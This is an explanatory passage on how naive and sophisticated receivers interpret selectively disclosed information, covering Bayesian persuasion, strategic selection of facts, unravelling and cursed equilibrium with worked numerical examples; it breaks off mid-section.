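# Naive receivers who take signals at face value: effects on disclosure, experiments and prices

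## What does it mean to take a signal at face value?

In the economics of information, a naive receiver interprets what someone else has chosen to show as if nobody had chosen it. Suppose a seller has two customer reviews of a product and posts the better one. A naive buyer gives it the same weight as a review picked at random. The review is genuine and the buyer understands it, but the seller has a favourable review to post whenever at least one of the two customers was pleased. That happens fairly often even with a poor product, so a favourable posted review is weaker evidence of quality than the buyer thinks.

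The sender controls the information, and the receiver sees it and then acts. Here the sender is the seller, and the receiver decides whether to buy. The state is the fact the receiver would like to know, in this case whether the product is good or bad. A signal is whatever the receiver observes, which can be a test result, a review, a spoken claim or silence. An experiment is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. A laboratory test is an experiment in this sense, and so is posting the better of two reviews. The probabilities the receiver assigns to the states are called the prior before the signal and the posterior after it. Usage varies, and *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which introduced the standard model of a sender who designs experiments, calls the experiment a "signal" and the thing observed a "realization".

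### Bayes' rule and the averaging constraint

Let the buyer start with a prior of 1/2 that the product is good. A customer writes a favourable review of a good product with probability 0.8, and of a bad one with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule turns these numbers into a posterior. It multiplies the prior of each state by the probability of the signal in that state, then divides by the overall probability of the signal. After one favourable review, picked at random,

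P(good | favourable) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

After an unfavourable one the same steps give 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4.

If the seller posts the better of two reviews, the same rule applies with different probabilities. A good product now yields a favourable posting unless both customers were displeased, so with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. For a bad product, the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The correct posterior is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.64) = 60% after a favourable posting and 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36) = 10% after an unfavourable one. A sophisticated receiver, whom some authors call "wary" or "rational", makes this second calculation. She can do so without seeing the hidden review because she knows the seller's strategy.

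Such a receiver can be wrong in any single case, but nobody can fool her on average. Write μ(ω) for the prior of state ω, π(s | ω) for the probability of signal s in that state, and P(s) for the overall probability of the signal. Bayes' rule is then

μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω) μ(ω) / P(s).

Multiplying both sides by P(s) and adding up over all signals gives the average posterior on the left, weighted by how often each signal occurs, and μ(ω) times the sum of π(s | ω) on the right. That sum is 1, because some signal always occurs, so the average posterior equals the prior. With a random review, 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, and with the better of two, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1/2. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors that meets this condition "Bayes plausible". They prove that for any such set, some experiment produces it, so Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction.

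The constraint applies to beliefs, but a sender can still greatly influence actions. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor must by law report the full result of an investigation, but designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent. Her belief in guilt is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, which still averages to 30%.

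A naive receiver's beliefs need not satisfy the constraint. A buyer who takes the posted review for a random one puts the probability that the product is good at 2/3 after a favourable posting and 1/4 after an unfavourable one. Because favourable postings appear 80% of the time, his average belief is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 7/12, or about 58%, although only half of such products are good. He is too optimistic after either signal. The favourable posting is weaker evidence than he supposes, and the unfavourable one is much worse news, since it means that both customers were displeased. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen note the same two effects in medicine. If the healthiest patients take a new treatment, good outcomes become more likely but are weaker evidence that the treatment works.

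The buyer updates correctly given his beliefs about the seller, but those beliefs are wrong. He expects favourable reviews 60% of the time, and at that rate his two posteriors would average to exactly 1/2. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes the naive receiver in the same way, as a Bayesian with wrong beliefs about the sender's strategy.

The gap between the two receivers' beliefs can become very wide when the sender has more to choose from. In an experiment by Farina and colleagues, an urn is red or yellow with equal chance, and balls marked A make up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. If one ball is drawn at random and is marked A, the probability that the urn is red is 82%. If a sender instead draws fifty balls, with replacement, and shows the best one, she will have an A to show more than 99% of the time from either urn.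 The A then carries almost no information, so the correct belief is barely above 50%, but a receiver who takes the ball at face value still puts the probability of red at 82%.

A person can hold a wrong belief without being fooled on average, though. Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* studies people who know the long-run statistics but fit a mistaken causal model to them. In one example, a product's quality is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and its review score equals its quality, plus one point if the firm sponsored the review. Suppose the firm sponsors half the reviews of its bad products and none of the reviews of its good ones. Then two-thirds of the products that score 1 are good.

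One consumer knows how often firms sponsor reviews but thinks sponsorship is unrelated to quality. After a score of 1, he puts the chance that the product is good at 3/4, and his estimates average 9/16 instead of 1/2. A more cynical consumer thinks quality affects the score only through sponsorship. His beliefs are less accurate after each score: 4/9 after a score of 1, and 2/3 after a score of 0, which only bad products receive. Yet they average 1/2, so the firm cannot raise its average reputation with him. Spiegler traces systematic bias to one kind of causal error, neglecting a direct correlation between two things that the person regards as causes of a third, as the first consumer does with sponsorship and quality. Spiegler links this neglect to "cursedness", the idea behind cursed equilibrium, in which players underestimate how much other people's actions depend on what those people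 know.

### Four mistakes

People can misread a signal in at least four ways, and the literature calls all of them "naive". The table gives an example of each, using the same product and the same prior of 50%. Where two figures appear together, the first is the belief after the better signal and the second is the belief after the worse one.

| Mistake | What the seller does | Correct belief that the product is good | Naive belief | Naive belief on average |
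|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a selected fact as randomly drawn | Posts the better of two reviews | 60% / 10% | 67% / 25% | 58% |
| Treating silence as no news | Posts her only review if it is favourable, otherwise nothing | 67% / 25% | 67% / 50% | 60% |
| Believing an unproven claim | Says that the product is good, whatever the truth | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Using the wrong error rates for a test | Publishes one random review; the buyer thinks that bad products earn praise 20% of the time, when the true figure is 40% | 67% / 25% | 80% / 20% | 56% |

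In each row the buyer has the right prior and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but he uses the wrong π, the probability of the signal in each state.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, call a buyer "unwary" if he treats a selected fact as random. In their model of a product with two attributes, he correctly values the attribute he sees but overrates the one he does not see. A buyer who ignores a missing review makes a related error. He reads every posted review correctly and goes wrong only when there is nothing to read, because he overlooks what *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes as the link between the sender's private information and her choice to disclose. Farina and colleagues attribute both errors to a single type of person, who neglects selection when evidence arrives and draws no inference when it is withheld. The term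 "cursed receiver" here refers to this type: someone who rightly believes proven facts but infers too little from the sender's choice to show or hide them.

A credulous receiver makes the cruder error of believing unproven claims. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, define him as someone who cannot anticipate how the sender will use language in equilibrium and relies instead on an outside convention, such as the presumption that people tell the truth. He knows what the words mean, and would reach the right belief if the sender were honest. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) writes this as μ(m) = m, meaning that the belief after message m is m itself. It suggests that people might behave this way because full Bayesian inference about who is saying what to whom in a social network is too hard to compute. A less extreme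 receiver may discount the claim, but by too little. Level-k models capture this by limiting how many steps people reason about one another.

A buyer who uses the wrong error rates makes a mistake that doesn't involve selection, since the seller hides nothing and the buyer knows it. He correctly takes a favourable review as better news than an unfavourable one, and is wrong only about how much each should change his beliefs. Some authors use "naive" more broadly still. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) describes a naive receiver who sees exactly which experiment the sender chose but updates from a wrong prior, because he treats two related features of the world as independent.

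Other receivers know the error rates but misjudge how far to move their beliefs. Someone who always goes half-way from the prior to the correct posterior would hold beliefs of 58% and 37.5% after a random review. Both are wrong, but they average to 50%. The averaging test therefore detects systematic optimism or pessimism but misses errors of degree, which can also be harmful. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that a malevolent party can exploit without limit a person whose posteriors lie further from the prior than Bayes' rule allows. By contrast, *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that a receiver with a linear bias never does worse on average with the sender's experiment than with no information.

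Many models put naive and sophisticated receivers in the same audience, with α as the share who are naive. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) has a single receiver and uses α for the probability that this receiver is naive. The sender knows α but cannot tell which kind of receiver she faces, so a message aimed at naive receivers also reaches sophisticated ones, who see through it.

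### What the sender is able to do

Which of these mistakes can arise depends on the sender's powers, and economists work with three main settings.

Under commitment, the sender fixes an experiment in advance and reports every result, like the prosecutor above. She may design the experiment to suit herself, but the receiver sees the design. Selection neglect and misplaced trust in bare claims therefore cannot arise, though the receiver can still misjudge the experiment's error rates.

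Under verifiable disclosure, the sender learns the facts before she decides what to show. She may stay silent or be vague, but she cannot lie. Farina and colleagues give as examples a journalist choosing which events to report, a defence lawyer choosing evidence and a firm choosing which features to advertise. They distinguish concealing evidence from selecting it. A sender with room to show all her evidence can only conceal some of it, and the receiver may be misled by treating silence as no news. When she has more evidence than she has room to show, she can also select from it, so the evidence she does show can mislead the receiver too.

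Cheap talk is communication in which the sender can make any claim without penalty and nobody can check it. Ottaviani and Squintani note that when everyone is sophisticated, deception is impossible in equilibrium because the receiver corrects for any exaggeration. A conflict of interest then only reduces how much the sender can credibly convey. Exaggeration benefits the sender when some receivers are credulous.

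Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, fit the three settings into one framework. The sender publicly announces a rule for what she will say in each state, then learns the state and may privately revise the rule. Her commitment is the probability that the announced rule, rather than the revised one, produces the message. If that probability is zero, the game is cheap talk when she can misreport and verifiable disclosure when she cannot. If it is one, the game is Kamenica and Gentzkow's. Fréchette and colleagues predict that, with sophisticated receivers, more commitment raises the amount of information conveyed when claims are unverifiable and lowers it when they are verifiable.

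Real senders often combine features of these settings. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, give the example of a drug company that must preregister and report some clinical trials, but can run more after approval and withhold bad results, even where the law requires reporting them. They cite Merck, which delayed releasing data from such trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. In their model, the sender commits to one public experiment, then privately runs more and discloses whichever outcomes she likes. They define the receiver's "naive belief" as the posterior that would be correct if the sender had disclosed every outcome. A doctor who suspects hidden trials should hold a different belief. But if the doctor knows the maximum number of extra trials the company could have run, and the company publishes that many, no results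 are missing and the naive belief is correct.

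## What does a sender show when it can choose which fact to reveal?

Hoffmann and colleagues build their model on the simplest case of selection, in which a sender has two true facts and can show only one. In their example, ski resorts on Facebook choose which of their real attractions to advertise to each user. They show family activities to married users with children, and snowboarding and parties to younger users.

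In the model, an offer is worth u₁ + u₂ to the receiver. Each component is the value he places on one attribute, such as a resort's slopes or its nightlife. The components are independent draws from the same distribution F, with mean E[u]. The receiver knows F but neither component. If he refuses, he gets an outside option worth R. Prices are fixed, although Hoffmann and colleagues also study firms that set a personal price for each customer. The sender wants him to accept. It can let him learn the exact value of one component and cannot misstate it, but it cannot show both because his attention is limited or because air time or advertising space is short.

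A resort that knows nothing about its customers' tastes cannot pick the attribute each customer values more. It puts the same attribute on every billboard, so each customer in effect sees a random one of his two components. Any rule the resort fixes in advance, such as always showing the slopes, has the same effect, because both components follow the same distribution. A resort that has learned a customer's tastes can instead show him the larger component.

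Write x for the component the receiver sees. His valuation of the whole offer is x plus his estimate of the hidden component:

- Random disclosure: x + E[u]
- Selective disclosure, sophisticated receiver: x + E[u | u ≤ x]
- Selective disclosure, naive receiver: x + E[u]

The sophisticated receiver knows that the hidden component is no better than x, so she averages only over values up to x. The naive receiver uses the formula for random disclosure and omits a correction of

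E[u] − E[u | u ≤ x].

This correction is largest when x is low. If the components are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a receiver who doesn't make it overrates an offer by 0.05 after seeing 0.9, but by 0.4 after seeing 0.2. Hoffmann and colleagues describe such receivers as "effectively cursed". A later paper, *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026), studies a similar receiver, who averages whatever two rival advocates choose to show.

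### A worked case

The distribution is still uniform on (0, 1), so E[u] = 1/2 and an average offer is worth 1. Setting R = 1 as well makes the receiver indifferent before he learns anything.

Under random disclosure, the receiver accepts if the revealed component x plus 1/2 is at least 1, so he accepts when x ≥ 1/2, which happens half the time. If the sender instead reveals the larger component, a sophisticated receiver infers that the hidden one averages x/2. She values the offer at 1.5x and accepts if x ≥ 2/3. Both components fall below 2/3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, so she accepts with probability 5/9. A naive receiver still accepts if x ≥ 1/2. Both components fall below 1/2 with probability 1/4, so he accepts with probability 3/4.

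To find the true payoffs, note that the larger of two uniform draws has density 2x, and that an offer whose larger component is x is really worth 1.5x on average, whatever the receiver believes. The expected payoffs are then

- Random: 1/2 × 1 + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (x + 1/2) dx = 1/2 + 5/8 = 1.125
- Sophisticated: 4/9 × 1 + ∫ from 2/3 to 1 of 1.5x · 2x dx = 4/9 + 19/27 ≈ 1.148
- Naive: 1/4 × 1 + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of 1.5x · 2x dx = 1/4 + 7/8 = 1.125

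| | Random component | Larger component, sophisticated receiver | Larger component, naive receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest visible component that leads to acceptance | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability of accepting | 50% | 55.6% | 75% |
| Probability of accepting an offer worth less than R | 12.5% | 11.1% | 25% |
| Probability of refusing an offer worth more than R | 12.5% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Average payoff as the receiver sees it | 1.125 | 1.148 | 1.208 |
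| True expected payoff | 1.125 | 1.148 | 1.125 |

The receiver would get 1 with no information and 1.167 if he saw both components. A naive receiver expects 1.208, which is more than he could get with full information. Yet selection leaves him no worse off than random disclosure would. He wrongly accepts twice as often but never wrongly refuses, and with a uniform distribution these two effects cancel exactly.

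### Factual and inference channels

Hoffmann and colleagues split the effect of selection into two channels. The factual channel is the effect of showing the receiver a different component when he treats it as randomly chosen. The inference channel is the extra benefit that only a sophisticated receiver gets, by working out what the choice implies about the hidden component.

Write V(random), V(naive) and V(soph) for the three true payoffs. Let V(low) be the payoff of a receiver who sees the smaller component and takes it for a random one. A random component is the larger of the two half the time and the smaller half the time, so V(random) is the average of V(naive) and V(low). It follows that

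V(soph) − V(random) = ½ [V(naive) − V(low)] + [V(soph) − V(naive)].

The difference V(naive) − V(low) measures the factual channel and can have either sign. The inference channel, V(soph) − V(naive), is never negative, because a sophisticated receiver could always ignore her inferences and act like a naive one. In the worked case V(naive) and V(low) are both 1.125, so the whole gain of 0.023 comes from inference. It arises from the offers whose larger component lies between 1/2 and 2/3, about 19% of the total, which the naive receiver accepts and the sophisticated one rightly refuses.

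This explains how a biased choice of fact can be more informative than an unbiased one. If a randomly chosen component turns out to be 0.3, the offer could be worth anything from 0.3 to 1.3. If 0.3 is the larger component, the offer is worth at most 0.6. The receiver learns less about the hidden component from selection when the revealed component x is high, and nothing when x = 1. On average, though, selection halves the remaining variance, from 1/12 to 1/24.

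In an earlier version of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues explain this differently. Someone who sees a random component doesn't know whether it is the better or the worse of the two, while someone who expects selection knows it is the better one. That knowledge is useful, so selection can be less informative than a random draw only if the worse component would have been more useful to see, by enough to outweigh the benefit of knowing which one was shown.

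### When a naive receiver gains from selection

The exact balance in the uniform case depends on the distribution being uniform. Suppose instead that the density of each component is symmetric and has a single peak, like a bell curve. Hoffmann and colleagues show (Proposition 1) that selection then helps the naive receiver if he would have refused the offer without any information (R above 2E[u], the value of an average offer) and harms him if he would have accepted it (R below 2E[u]). At R = 2E[u] he breaks even.

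The naive receiver accepts an offer if its visible component clears the bar t = R − E[u], whether that component was disclosed at random or selected by the sender. If both components clear the bar, he accepts either way, and if neither does, he refuses either way. Selection matters only for mixed offers, in which one component clears the bar and the other does not. He accepts half of these under random disclosure and all of them under selection, so he gains from selection if mixed offers are worth more than R on average.

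In a mixed offer, the visible component exceeds the bar t by an average of m = E[u | u ≥ t] − t, and the hidden component falls short of the mean by an average of s = E[u] − E[u | u < t]. Since R = t + E[u], the offer is worth R + m − s on average, so the naive receiver gains when m exceeds s. For the uniform distribution on (0, 1), m and s both equal (1 − t)/2, so he breaks even wherever the bar lies.

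With any symmetric density, m = s if the bar is exactly at the mean. Now place the bar a distance d above the mean, and let q be the probability that a component clears it. Deviations above and below the mean must balance, so s(1 − q) = (m + d)q. Using this to replace s, the condition m ≥ s becomes

m(1 − 2q) ≥ dq.

Let h be the height of the density at the bar. Three steps complete the argument:

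- By symmetry, 1 − 2q is the probability that a component lies within d of the mean. The density is at least h throughout that interval, which is 2d wide, so 1 − 2q ≥ 2dh.
- Above the bar the density is at most h. The probability q must therefore spread over a stretch at least q/h long, and its average distance from the bar is at least half of that, so m ≥ q/(2h).
- Multiplying the two inequalities gives m(1 − 2q) ≥ dq.

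If the bar lies below the mean, the mirror-image argument gives m ≤ s, and the naive receiver loses. Hoffmann and colleagues instead prove the result by matching each offer that falls short of R with one that exceeds R by the same amount. When R is above 2E[u], the good offer in each pair lies closer to the centre of the distribution, where offers are more common.

For example, with a triangular density on (0, 1) that peaks at 1/2, the bar is at 0.75 when R = 1.25. On average, the visible component of a mixed offer then exceeds the bar by 0.083 and the hidden one falls short of the mean by 0.048. The extra acceptances are worthwhile because the margin is larger than the shortfall. When R = 0.75, the bar is at 0.25, and the extra acceptances are not worthwhile because the average margin of 0.298 is smaller than the average shortfall of 0.333.

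A sender's selection of which fact to reveal can make the receiver less likely to refuse a good offer but more likely to accept a bad one. A receiver with a good outside option is inclined to refuse, and a single random fact often fails to show him that an offer is worth taking. Selection makes him more willing to accept, so he takes many of the good offers he would otherwise have refused. A receiver with a poor outside option accepts nearly everything. Most of the few offers he refuses are not worth taking, and selection leads him to accept some of those too. The 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* reports a similar effect for an evaluator who judges a treatment from hand-picked results. If she strongly favours rejection beforehand, selection can help her even when she does not anticipate it.

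Proposition 1 depends on the shape of the distribution. If the density is U-shaped, so that extreme values are the most common, the result reverses and the naive receiver gains only when R is at most 2E[u]. With an exponential distribution, he gains at every R, because the average margin above any bar is E[u] and the shortfall is always smaller. With the mirror image of the exponential, which has its long tail at the bottom, he loses at every R.

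### What log-concavity does for a sophisticated receiver

A sophisticated receiver benefits from selection in many more cases. The main condition is that the distribution function F is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. This rules out a thick tail of very poor values. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions satisfy the condition.

Under log-concavity, when the visible component x rises by one unit, the receiver's estimate of the hidden one, E[u | u ≤ x], rises by at most one unit, so her valuation of the whole offer rises by at most two. Under random disclosure, a valuation within a small ε of the maximum requires a visible component within ε of its own maximum. Under selection, a component within ε/2 is always enough, and sometimes a worse one is too. The sender also has two components to choose from, and so two chances of having one that good. Very high valuations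 are therefore at least as common under selection as under random disclosure, and usually more common.

The receiver updates correctly, so her valuations must still average 2E[u]. If high valuations become more common, low ones must too. In the uniform case, valuations run from 0.5 to 1.5 under random disclosure and from 0 to 1.5 under selection. The wider spread benefits her because she can refuse and get R whenever her valuation is below R. She therefore gains from unusually good news and avoids the losses from unusually bad news.

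Log-concavity guarantees this result only if the two distributions of valuations cross just once. Hoffmann and colleagues check that they do for many standard distributions, then assume it for the rest of their analysis.

Selection can also hurt a sophisticated receiver. Suppose each of the offer's two components is worth 1 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise, and let R = 1.85. If a randomly chosen component turns out to be 1, the offer is worth 1.9 on average, so she accepts. With selection, a 1 appears 99% of the time, and the offer is then worth only 1.82 on average. She therefore refuses whatever she sees, and the disclosure is useless to her. With R = 0.5, however, the same selection helps, because she should refuse only when both components are worth 0, and the sender shows a 0 only in that case. Hoffmann and colleagues find the same pattern, a loss when R is high and a gain when R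 is low, for beta distributions whose density grows without limit at the upper end.

The hidden fact in this model is part of what the receiver is buying, so knowing an upper limit on it is useful in itself. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, every draw is instead a noisy measurement of the same unknown quantity, and hidden draws matter only as further evidence about it. Seeing the best of several draws helps an evaluator who expects selection if the noise is normal, harms her if it is exponential, and makes no difference if it follows the Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme values.

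How much a receiver can learn also depends on how many facts the sender can choose from. Farina and colleagues calculate the correlation between a sophisticated receiver's estimate and the truth in their urn game when the sender can show three balls. They predict a correlation of 0.70 if the sender has only three balls, 0.85 if she has ten, and 0.24 if she has fifty. They explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. A larger pool makes it easier for a sender with a bad urn to imitate one with a good urn, but it also makes poor evidence more revealing, since a sender with so much choice would have shown something better if she could. With fifty balls, the first effect outweighs the second.

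### Why the sender selects even when it would rather not

The receiver values the offer more when the component he sees is higher, whatever he believes about how the sender chooses which one to show. A sender that knows both components will therefore show the larger one, and doesn't need to know whether the receiver is naive.

This simple rule requires the two attributes to matter equally. Suppose the slopes count twice as much as the nightlife, so the offer is worth 2u₁ + u₂. For a customer with u₁ = 0.4 and u₂ = 0.6, its true value is 1.4. If he is naive, he values it at 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 after seeing the slopes and at 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 after seeing the nightlife, so the resort shows him the nightlife. This would backfire with a sophisticated customer, who would take silence about the more important attribute as bad news. In the equilibrium that Hoffmann and colleagues derive for uniform values,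 she would value the offer at only 0.9 after seeing the nightlife but at 1.2 after seeing the slopes, so the resort shows her the slopes.

Return to equal weights and uniform values, and let R = 0.6. The table gives the probability that the customer accepts.

| | Resort shows a random component | Resort shows the larger component |
|---|---|---|
| Customer expects a random component | 90% | 99% |
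| Customer expects the larger component | 60% | 84% |

In each row, the resort does better by selecting which component to show. A sophisticated customer expects this, so acceptance is 84%. The resort would prefer 90%, which it could get if the customer believed a promise to show a random component. But it could then secretly break the promise and raise acceptance to 99%. The promise is therefore not credible unless customers can observe whether the resort collects data on their tastes, or its reputation depends on not using the data. A legal duty to ask for consent can also make the promise credible.

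Whether the sender wants to make such a promise depends on R. Selection spreads out a sophisticated customer's valuations. This helps a sender whose average customer would otherwise refuse, but it hurts one whose offer most people would accept anyway, because it mainly gives more of them a reason to refuse. In the uniform case, the sender gains from the promise only when R is below 3/4. Hoffmann and colleagues associate a low R with a mass market and a high R with a niche one. At R = 1, as in the worked case, selection raises acceptance from 50% to 55.6% even though the customer sees through it, so the sender has no use for a promise. At R = 0.6, the promise would help the resort but lower a sophisticated customer's expected payoff from 1.032 to 1.005.

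Selection can also waste resources when the sender has to pay to gather the facts. The 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* considers a researcher who can collect extra data and report only the best results to an evaluator who expects this. With Gumbel noise, selection changes neither the chance of approval nor the quality of the evaluator's decision. The researcher is therefore worse off by the cost of the extra data, and would gain from a binding commitment not to collect it.

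Naive customers give the sender less reason to commit. Suppose a share α of the resort's customers are naive, R is still 0.6, and the resort must adopt one data policy for all of them. If it selects, 99% of naive customers and 84% of sophisticated ones accept, or 84% + 15% × α overall. This exceeds the 90% who accept under a credible promise once α is above 40%. Hoffmann and colleagues note that sophisticated receivers can benefit from the presence of naive ones, because a large enough naive share leads the sender to select openly. In the uniform case, selection doesn't hurt naive customers, since their true payoff is 1.005 under either policy.

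## What happens when receivers do not treat silence as bad news?

Many senders choose between revealing what they know and saying nothing, unlike a ski resort that has room to advertise only one of its two attractions and always shows one. For example, a restaurant can put its hygiene grade in the window or leave the window empty. If every passer-by reasons correctly, an empty window hides almost nothing. But if some are naive and don't treat it as bad news, a restaurant with a poor grade can gain by leaving the window empty.

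### Unravelling

The sender knows her type t, such as the quality of her product, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She can prove t at no cost or stay silent. The receiver tries to guess t as accurately as possible, and the sender wants the guess to be high.

Suppose the receiver treats silence as no news and guesses 1/2. Every type above 1/2 then gains by disclosing, so only the types below 1/2 stay silent. A receiver who realises this lowers her guess to their average, 1/4. Types between 1/4 and 1/2 now disclose too, and the guess falls to 1/8. Each round of reasoning halves the guess, until every type above 0 discloses. Silence can then only mean type 0, so that type gains nothing by hiding. Economists call this process unravelling.

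Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman on commission holds several pieces of data about a product. He may withhold them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misreport them. The buyer buys more when she thinks the product is better.

The proof relies only on the fact that a buyer who updates correctly cannot overestimate quality on average, so it requires no rounds of reasoning. The salesman can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate must be at least as high as it would be under full disclosure, whatever the data are. If it were ever higher, she would overestimate quality on average. Her estimate is therefore the same as under full disclosure, and the salesman in effect hides nothing. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman on warranties. He calls the buyer's attitude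 "extreme skepticism" because she assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as his report allows.

The buyer must also know that the salesman has the data. Milgrom assumes that she can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without this assumption, a sender may be silent because he has nothing to disclose, and even sophisticated receivers no longer learn everything. If the sender in the uniform example has no proof to show half the time, senders with types below about 0.41 can stay silent, and receivers cannot distinguish them from senders without proof.

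Naive receivers undermine the proof at a different step, because the averaging constraint does not bind their beliefs.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between senders can make up for a lack of scepticism. They found that a single interested party may be enough to bring out all the facts if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the party wants. Even several parties may not reveal everything to an unsophisticated decision-maker, but competition can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

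In the uniform example, if the receiver always guesses 1/2 after silence, a sender who wants a high guess hides every type below 1/2. Adding a second sender who also wants a high guess doesn't help the receiver, because both hide the same types. But a second sender who wants a low guess will prove every type below 1/2, so the receiver learns the truth in every case without inferring anything from silence.

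### Cursed equilibrium

Receivers can fall anywhere between fully sceptical and fully naive. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, describe this range with a single number, χ (chi). Their main aim was to explain the winner's curse, in which an auction's winner pays too much because he overlooks what his rivals' lower bids imply about the object's value.

Write μ(t) for the prior probability of type t, and σ(a | t) for the probability that this type takes action a, such as staying silent. Across all types, the overall probability of the action is

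σ̄(a) = Σ μ(t) σ(a | t).

A player with cursedness χ, a number from 0 to 1, believes that type t takes action a with probability

χ σ̄(a) + (1 − χ) σ(a | t).

In a χ-cursed equilibrium, each player gives weight χ to the idea that another player's action has nothing to do with what that player knows, and chooses the best action given that belief. With χ = 0, this is ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which everyone responds optimally to the others' true strategies. With χ = 1, players are "fully cursed" and see no connection between the others' actions and their information.

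A cursed player is right about how often each action occurs, because averaging his beliefs over all types gives σ̄(a) again. He is wrong only about which types take it. His belief after silence, S, follows from Bayes' rule. Multiplying the perceived probability of silence by the prior and dividing by the overall probability of silence gives

μ(t) [χ σ̄(S) + (1 − χ) σ(S | t)] / σ̄(S) = χ μ(t) + (1 − χ) μ(t | S),

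where μ(t | S) is the correct posterior. The cursed belief is thus a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior, with weight χ on the prior.

Eyster and Rabin informally explain how people might become fully cursed. Each new generation of players sees how earlier players behaved, but not what those players knew or how well they did. A diner might know how many restaurants leave their windows empty, and roughly how clean restaurants are in general, without connecting the two. Eyster and Rabin doubt that a similar story would justify values of χ strictly between 0 and 1. They defend the model mainly because it fits the data. In the experiments they reanalyse, every χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than χ = 0, except in one condition of one experiment.

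If a receiver applied the formula after every action, his beliefs would still average to the prior, so the formula alone does not explain why naive receivers are too optimistic. Eyster and Rabin note that the disclosure game falls outside their formal definition, which requires every type to have the same actions available, because only type t can prove that the type is t. They therefore assume that a cursed receiver fully believes a proven fact and applies the formula only to silence. He is too optimistic because he takes good news at its full value but discounts the bad news that silence conveys.

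### How many types stay silent

Return to the uniform example, and let a share α of the audience be fully cursed and the rest sophisticated. Suppose types below some threshold r stay silent. The fully cursed receivers guess 1/2 after silence, and the sophisticated ones guess r/2, the true average of the silent types. The sender cares about the average guess, so the type at the threshold must do equally well either way:

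r = α × 1/2 + (1 − α) × r/2.

Solving for r gives

r = α / (1 + α).

If types are uniformly distributed and 10% of the audience is naive, the lowest eleventh of types stay silent. That share rises to a third when half the audience is naive, and to half when the whole audience is. A few naive receivers therefore weaken unravelling only slightly. For other distributions, the threshold r below which types stay silent solves r = α E[t] + (1 − α) E[t | t ≤ r], where t is the type and α is the naive share of the audience.

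With α = 1/2, senders are silent a third of the time. A fully cursed receiver knows this but thinks every type is silent a third of the time. He therefore guesses 1/2 after silence and expects the types that disclose to average 1/2 too, but they actually average 2/3. Because he believes what they prove, his average guess is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 11/18, or about 0.61, which is higher than the average type of 0.5.

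Sophisticated receivers also lose accuracy, even though their guesses are correct on average. If all receivers were sophisticated, they would learn every type exactly. Once naive receivers make silence worthwhile, sophisticated receivers know only that a silent type is below r.

Eyster and Rabin analyse a reversed version of this game, in which everyone has the same χ and the sender wants a low guess. The sender is a politician whose type measures how recently they did something unseemly. Politicians with types above 1/(1 + χ) say nothing. In an example from the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush said that he had not used cocaine in the past 25 years but would not discuss earlier years. They argue that a fully rational voter should infer something from his choice of 25 years.

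If the sender instead wants a high guess, as in the uniform example, and everyone in the audience is χ-cursed, the audience guesses χ × 1/2 + (1 − χ) × r/2 after silence. This is the average guess of the mixed audience with χ in place of α, so the threshold is χ/(1 + χ). *Notes on Inferential Naivety in Games* (Eyster and Rabin, 2007) lets cursedness vary between players, and the mixed audience is then the case where a share α has χ = 1 and the rest have χ = 0.

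The sender hides the same types from both audiences, but the audiences make different errors. With χ = 1/2, everyone guesses 1/3 after silence, although the true average is 1/6. With α = 1/2, half the audience guesses 1/2 and the other half correctly guesses 1/6. The average guess is 1/3 in both cases, but squaring gives large errors more weight, so naivety adds twice as much to the mean squared error in the mixed audience.

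### Why yes-or-no choices are different

The match between the two audiences depends on the sender caring only about the average guess. Suppose instead that each receiver accepts an offer if he thinks t is at least 0.4, and the sender wants as many acceptances as possible. Types above 0.4 can get everyone to accept by disclosing, and suppose they do. Lower types gain nothing by disclosing, so they stay silent, and the average silent type is 0.2.

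In a mixed audience, naive receivers guess 0.5 after silence and accept, while sophisticated ones guess 0.2 and refuse. A share α of the audience therefore accepts each bad offer. If everyone is χ-cursed, they all guess 0.2 + 0.3χ, which reaches 0.4 only when χ is at least 2/3. The two audiences now behave quite differently:
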